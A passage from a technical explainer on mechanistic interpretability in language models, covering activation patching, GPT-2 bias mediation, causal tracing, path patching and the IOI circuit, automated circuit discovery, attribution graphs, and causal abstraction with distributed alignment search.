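The denoising and noising effects are both indirect effects, since each changes the component and leaves the input alone, but they differ in which input they hold fixed. The direct effect and the noising effect always add up to the total effect, because $Y(a, M(a'))$ cancels. The direct effect and the denoising effect add up to the total only if the denoising and noising effects are equal, as they would be in a linear model. Here the direct and denoising effects add up to 7. For Pearl's patient, adding the aspirin without the drug achieves nothing, so the denoising effect is zero, but taking the aspirin away from the treated patient undoes the whole recovery, so the noising effect equals the total effect.

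Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit (a set of components that together carry out one behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random words.

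Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. A large denoising effect in a late layer therefore doesn't mean the earlier components were unimportant.

### One name for two effects

Papers use "natural indirect effect" for either of these quantities. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the input at its baseline and changes the mediator, which corresponds to denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call that the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for noising, which they describe as the current default for measuring components of transformers. Statisticians sometimes use the name for both. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with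 Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect.

| | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the patched run | corrupted | clean |
| Value inserted | clean | corrupted |
| Pearl's name | natural indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues' name | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
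| Names in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* | pure natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |

Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" more broadly, to mean the change in any chosen measure when a component takes a different value while the input stays the same. This covers both directions, and replacement values that don't come from a particular input, such as zero or an average over many texts.

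The result of patching in either direction depends on the pair of inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the phrase finds components that deal with the language.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues were the first to apply this framework widely to a language model, and Mueller and colleagues credit the study with popularising causal methods in the field. Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models that are tiny by today's standards, to find which components make the model associate occupations with a gender.

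They measured bias as a ratio of probabilities, with the pronoun that goes against the stereotype on top. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio was about 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man". After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

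$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The edit made the ratio about 94 times as large. The indirect effect is the proportional change in the ratio when "nurse" stays in the sentence but one component is set to the value it had with "man". The direct effect is the proportional change when the word is changed to "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value.

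This patch follows Pearl's definition of the indirect effect, with the original sentence as the baseline. It is denoising if the edited sentence is considered the clean one. But a researcher studying the stereotype as the target behaviour would call the "nurse" sentence clean, which would make the same patch noising. Knowing which sentence the model was running on is therefore more informative than either label.

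The total effect is also an imperfect measure of bias, because part of it comes from the model's knowledge that "man" goes with "he". Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", for a ratio of 1. If "man" still produced a ratio of 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1 rather than zero.

The study used three datasets. Professions combines 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 examples like the one about the nurse. Winobias and Winogender contain sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. Here the edit changes "she" to "he".

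| Model | Parameters | Total effect, Professions | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82M | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 116.0 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558M | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

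The effects are tiny with random weights, so the association comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grew with model size, but Vig and colleagues calculated it after removing the examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. Without this filter, the effect for GPT-2 small on Winobias falls from 0.249 to 0.115.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and on Winobias the ones with large indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers. A greedy search, adding one head at a time, found 10 heads that together matched the effect of patching all 144. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads had negative effects that cancelled some of the positive ones in the total for all 144, so a well-chosen group can match that total even if heads outside it matter.

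The individual effects of the heads also added up to nearly the joint effect of all heads, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work largely independently, though the similarity of the paired sentences may also have contributed to this result.

For neurons, the individual effects summed to far less than the joint effect. On Professions, Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the occupation. The individual effects summed to 4.0 in GPT-2 small, compared with 112.3 when they patched all the neurons together. In GPT-2 xl the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues interpret this as neurons reinforcing one another, but some of the gap could come from measuring bias as a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, and these effects sum to 2. If the neurons act independently and together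 quadruple the ratio, their joint effect is 3.

The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and about 4% of all neurons were enough to match the full effect. The embeddings mattered, as expected, since replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. Effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed and depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

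### Attention weights or head outputs

In the experiments on heads, the mediator was the head's attention weights. Many later studies patch the head's output instead. The two interventions test different things, as the formula for a head shows. Running the corrupted input with clean attention weights gives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}^{\text{clean}}\, v_j^{\text{corrupted}}\, W_O$$

while patching the output gives

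$$\sum_j a_{ij}^{\text{clean}}\, v_j^{\text{clean}}\, W_O$$

Patching the attention weights changes where the head attends, but the head still copies vectors from the corrupted run. Patching the head's output changes both where it attends and what it copies. Suppose a head always gives the subject of the sentence a weight of 0.9, whether the subject is "key" or "keys". Patching its weights would do nothing, because they are the same in both runs. Patching its output could switch the verb from "are" to "is", because the vector it copies contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

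In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, the joint indirect effect of the heads was larger than the direct effect, and Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads mediate most of the bias. More exactly, most of the bias depends on where the heads attend. If a head's attention weights stay the same but it copies a different vector, the study counts any resulting effect on the output as direct, whereas a study that patched head outputs would count it as indirect.

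### Choosing the mediator

Heads and neurons are convenient mediators because they are already separate parts of the network, but nothing guarantees that the network organises its computation along those lines. Mueller and colleagues compare the main options:

| Mediator | Main advantage | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a layer | There are few to test | Knowing the rough location is enough |
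| Neuron | It is a single number, and researchers can test every one | Concepts line up with individual neurons |
| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they link positions | One head has one main function |
| Direction or subspace | It can capture a concept spread over many neurons | The concept is linear, and the researcher knows what to look for |
| Learned feature | The researcher needs no hypothesis in advance | The features match something the network uses |

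Larger mediators tend to have larger effects, but these effects are less informative about the mechanism. Replacing the residual stream at every position after some layer reproduces the total effect in full, because no other channel carries information forward. This would happen in any transformer, so it doesn't help explain how a particular one works. Patching the residual stream at a single position is more informative, but the vector there still combines many kinds of information. Mueller and colleagues recommend layers mainly as a starting point for finer tests.

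Neurons are the smallest of the network's own components, but many respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. If the two inputs differ in more than one of these, patching the neuron changes them all at once. Groups of neurons are more flexible, but a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible groups, far too many to test. Heads can also have several functions, and other heads can compensate when a researcher disables one, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is.

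A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. The number of the subject might correspond to

$$d = 0.6\,h_{12} - 0.8\,h_{40}$$

where $h_{12}$ and $h_{40}$ are two entries of the vector at "key". A researcher could then patch only this combination and leave the rest of the vector alone. Since there are infinitely many directions, finding the right one takes an optimisation method and usually labelled examples. If the method only looks for a direction that predicts the subject's number, it may find one that the network doesn't use, so the intervention is still necessary.

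Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn, without labels, to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People often find these features easier to interpret than neurons, but the reconstruction is imperfect, and someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Mueller and colleagues describe such methods as largely correlational until an intervention shows that a feature affects the output.

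A single direction, even a good one, may be too simple to represent some concepts. Mueller and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. Patching one direction in that plane would change only one coordinate of the day and could leave the model in a state that matches no day.

The best choice of mediator depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues consider an exhaustive search over heads, neurons or layers sufficient for roughly locating a behaviour, with tools such as causal tracing and path patching available for closer work. They suggest learned features for explaining a behaviour without a hypothesis. To test whether the network implements a hypothesised algorithm, they recommend searching for a subspace corresponding to each variable in the algorithm.

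## From single components to paths and circuits

Effects measured one component at a time don't show how the components connect. Suppose patching a head in layer 5 changes the verb the model predicts after "The key to the cabinets", and so does patching a head in layer 9. The earlier head might feed the later one, or the two might work separately, and their scores could be the same either way. Since 2022, researchers have extended mediation analysis to trace the paths between components.

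### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, measured denoising effects at every position and layer to find out where a model recalls facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the input with noise instead of using a second sentence:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the vector at every position after every layer.
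2. Run it again, but add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and it usually makes the model lose the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored vector, such as the one at "Needle" after layer 15. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do this for each position and layer in turn, and plot the recoveries as a heatmap.

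Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected so close to the output. The new finding was the earlier site, in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring only MLP outputs there recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

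They then tested whether these vectors acted through later MLPs. They restored a vector at the subject's last token as before, but held the later MLPs at that position to their noisy outputs. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, which shows that they had been acting through those MLPs, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

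Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. The noise removes everything the model knows about the subject, however, including which building it is. A vector that merely identifies the Space Needle could therefore restore "Seattle" as well as one that already contains the city. (Whether tracing finds the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.)

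### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes what a component sends to everything downstream. Path patching changes only what it sends to a chosen receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique, which takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted input and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean input and store the same outputs.
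3. Run the clean input again with the sending head set to its corrupted output and every other head held at its clean output. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the clean input once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

The effect of this connection is the drop in logit difference from the second run to the fourth. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route through a head between the sender and the receiver. The MLPs still recompute, so a "direct" connection can include them.

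The receiver can be the final vector, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits. It can also be just the query, key or value of another head, which separates the sender's effect on where that head attends from its effect on what the head copies. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the technique to any number of paths.

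### Twenty-six heads that find a name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small performs a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small assigns the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. For the corrupted inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats.

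Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching from each head to the logits to find three heads that strongly favour "Mary". These name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each name mover's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

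Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. These heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first one. Further steps back led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers starting from zero.)

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
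| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", using what the previous-token heads put there, and also mark the repeat |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
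| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the regular name movers are disabled |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that repeats, and outputs the other. The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, giving "John" the higher logit. The heads therefore steer the name movers mainly by position.

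To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original logit difference. But if it included everything the model uses, removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random subsets and for whole groups, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the full model's. The backup heads are one reason to expect such gaps, because their effects appear only when other heads with the same function are disabled, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note.

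Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to fool the model. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They left the MLPs in place throughout. Removing a single MLP usually did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed together, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

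### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the IOI circuit took many patching experiments and much human judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the pairs of inputs and the units, such as heads and MLPs. ACDC then treats these units as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one unit's output feeds into another.

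It starts with the full graph $G$ and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn, by replacing what passes along that edge with its corrupted value. It removes the edge for good if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $H$ is the graph that remains so far, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

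Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

Other results depended heavily on settings that people had to choose. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the measure for IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because these heads lower the logit difference and removing them looks like an improvement. With the KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. The results also depended on the choice of corrupted inputs and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

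### Attribution patching: replacing runs with gradients

ACDC needs a new run for each edge it tests, and larger models have far more parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that patching every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. For a component with value $m$ and an output measure $L$, such as the logit difference,

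$$\text{noising effect} \approx (m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

If a neuron's value is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is $(3-1)\times 0.5 = 1$. The two forward runs give the values of all components, and the backward pass gives all the gradients.

The formula assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values, which works badly for queries and keys because of the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and in the clean run the first position's score is 8 higher than the second's. The first position's attention weight is then about 0.9997. If the corrupted value makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5. But the softmax is nearly flat at the clean value, so the formula gives a fall of only about 0.003. Kramár and colleagues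 fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

Estimates can also fail when a component has opposing effects along different routes. If its direct effect is 1.0 and its effect through later components is −0.9, the total is 0.1. An 11% error in the second number can make the estimate almost zero. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. On one task in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement came from the attention fix. The researchers advise checking the highest-ranked components with exact patching.

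Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges instead of components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered hand-made circuits about as well as ACDC overall, and running ACDC on the edges that were kept improved the result.

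The formula also fails completely if $L$ is the KL divergence from the clean run's own predictions. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so all its gradients there are zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a later refinement in which Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over several points between two values instead of using the gradient at a single point.

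### Attribution graphs

All these circuits consist of heads, MLPs or neurons rather than learned features, which are more interpretable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP. They address this with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP using features, only a few of which are active at a time.

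In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that builds whole graphs this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained "cross-layer" transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

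Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. To study a single prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. With these changes, the output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt.

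With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier nodes. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its effect on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and through the heads' value and output matrices. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges, from the input tokens through the active features to the logits.

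Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and edges. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and combine them along paths much as rollout combines attention weights. This pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

In one example, Haiku completes the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from there to "DAG".

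Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because two models can give the same output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

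The cross-layer design may add to the mismatch. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph built from cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the graph doesn't show those steps.

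### What fixed attention leaves out

With the attention weights held fixed, the graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Vig and colleagues had done nearly the opposite, changing the attention weights and leaving the copied vectors unchanged.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the heads found that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads from the letter B to the answer "B" without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same gap, since the S-inhibition heads act by changing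 where the name movers attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. If the features at these positions have activities $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score is

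$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To keep this manageable, they use sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, so that no edge spans more than one layer of heads. The cost is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

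In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature on "Sally", but only in its effect on where these heads attended. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B, and further interventions supported this account.

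The decomposition explains scores, but the attention weight on each position also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still had to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, whose alignment produces high scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting how a head behaves across many texts.

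Researchers outside Anthropic have also taken up attribution graphs, helped by an open-source library that Anthropic released in May 2025 for use with open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to study planning in language models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines them with fact editing to locate knowledge. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to image generators, where the main influence moved from the text to the image as generation went on.

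Interpreting a graph still takes a lot of work because someone has to label the features and group those with similar roles. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for this work and reports useful results on 15 reference graphs from a single model. However, its grouping method ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position.

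## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

A circuit or an attribution graph shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and how they connect, but a person still has to interpret what each part represents. Wang and colleagues, for example, called some heads "name movers" after looking at what those heads attend to and copy. Causal abstraction is a way to test such interpretations. A researcher writes down a small algorithm, proposes which internal state stands for each of its variables, and checks whether patching those states changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

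### Why locating an effect is not enough

In the Space Needle example, a vector that restores the answer "Seattle" may contain the city or merely identify the building. We could distinguish these possibilities by patching the vector into a prompt about the height of the Eiffel Tower, but not by measuring the recovery more precisely. The model should give the Space Needle's height if the vector identifies the building, and still give the Eiffel Tower's height if the vector contains only the city.

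Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make the general case for this kind of test. They point out that weights and vectors already account for everything a network does, but not in terms that people can understand. They look for a clearer account at what David Marr, writing about the human mind, called the algorithmic level, between physical detail and input-output behaviour. An explanation at that level can be plausible but have nothing to do with the network's internals. Disabling components is a weak safeguard against this, because it can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Geiger and colleagues therefore require an explanation to name the variables, say where they are, and correctly predict what happens when someone changes them.

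### Causal models and alignment maps

Their running example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The obvious algorithm checks the left pair and the right pair, then compares the results. A network that always gives the right answer might use this algorithm or a different one.

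To compare the algorithm with the network, we treat both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. The algorithm has seven variables: four objects, the left equality, the right equality and the answer. The network has one variable for every neuron. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and recomputes the rest.

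An alignment map links the network to the algorithm. It assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, specifies which patterns of activity in that group correspond to each value, and leaves out any remaining neurons. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

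In symbols, let $\mathcal L$ be the network and $\mathcal H$ the high-level model. The alignment map consists of a group of neurons $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a function $\pi_X$ from the activity of that group to the values of $X$. Together these functions translate a complete state $\mathbf v$ of the network:

$$\tau(\mathbf v) = \big(\pi_X(\mathbf v_{\Pi_X})\big)_{X \in \mathcal H}$$

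They also determine a function $\omega$ that translates interventions. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if

$$\tau(\mathcal L_{\mathbf i}) = \mathcal H_{\omega(\mathbf i)}$$

for every intervention $\mathbf i$ on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here $\mathcal L_{\mathbf i}$ is the network's complete state under the intervention.

The definition comes from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who proposed a series of increasingly strict definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their examples suggest that the loosest one is too flexible, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains. A "strong" abstraction must cover every possible intervention on the high-level model. A constructive abstraction must also have a $\tau$ that splits into a separate function for each variable, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) spells out. *Causal Abstractions,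 Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. The extra condition lets a researcher say that one part of a network represents the left equality. Beckers and Halpern saw a use for their work in explainable AI, where often "the only available model is too complicated for humans to understand". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) then applied the definitions to neural networks.

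According to Geiger and colleagues, any alignment map amounts to three simplifications: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values. They built a small network by hand to illustrate this. Four neurons in its first hidden layer represent the left equality, and another four represent the right. If we drop the other hidden neurons, treat each group of four as one variable, and reduce each group's activity to true or false, we get the algorithm.

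### Swapping one variable

Geiger and colleagues use ordinary runs to decide which patterns of activity count as "true". Any pattern that the left-equality neurons show when the first two objects match counts as true, and any pattern they show otherwise counts as false. If the same pattern appears in both cases, the alignment fails. A pattern that no input produces counts as neither, so the test inserts only values that the network reaches in some run. This is activation patching, called interchange intervention in causal abstraction. The input that the network is processing is called the base, and the patched value comes from a run on another input, called the source.

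Suppose the base is A, A, B, C and the source is D, E, F, F. Only the left pair matches in the base, and only the right pair matches in the source, so both answers are false. Switching from one input to the other therefore has zero total effect, and a mediation study would have no difference in output to explain. But the algorithm predicts that moving the source's value for the left equality into the base will change the answer to true, because neither pair will then count as matching. A correct prediction here is impressive because neither input gives that answer by itself.

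One swap is rarely enough, however. The same patch would also produce "true" if the state contained only the identity of the first object, since the network would then process D, A, B, C. A different source, D, D, F, G, separates the two possibilities:

| What the patched state stands for | Predicted answer with source D, E, F, F | Predicted answer with source D, D, F, G |
|---|---|---|
| Left equality | true | false |
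| First object | true | true |
| Final answer | false | false |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. For a single variable $X$ and $N$ possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb 1\Big[\,\mathcal L\big(b;\ \Pi_X \leftarrow s\big) = \mathcal H\big(b;\ X \leftarrow s\big)\Big]$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the arrow means "takes its value from the run on". The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. With three possible objects, hierarchical equality has 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs, few enough to try them all, and the hand-built network passes every test. For larger tasks researchers sample pairs at random. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

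An IIA of 1 over all swaps means that the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. Trained networks seldom reach 1, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. The score depends on which swaps the researcher samples and on the choice to average their results. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* instead judged a high-level model by its largest error, a much stricter standard.

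### Distributed alignment search

Early studies gave each variable its own set of neurons and tried many possible sets. This method can miss a variable that is spread over neurons with other uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network that computes "and" with two hidden neurons. Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true.

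On the input (false, true) the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94), and on (true, true) it is (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron stands for the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the network answer "true", as it does for (true, true). But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". If we first rotate both states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each coordinate equals one input. Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and after we undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true". The proposed algorithm was correct, and the first test failed because it used the wrong axes.

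Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and take the state at a chosen layer from each run, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the axes but keeps lengths and angles.
3. Replace a chosen set of coordinates in the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate back, and let the network finish its run on the base.
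5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big[(1-m)\circ R\,h_b + m \circ R\,h_s\big]$$

where $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The network's own weights never change. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates.

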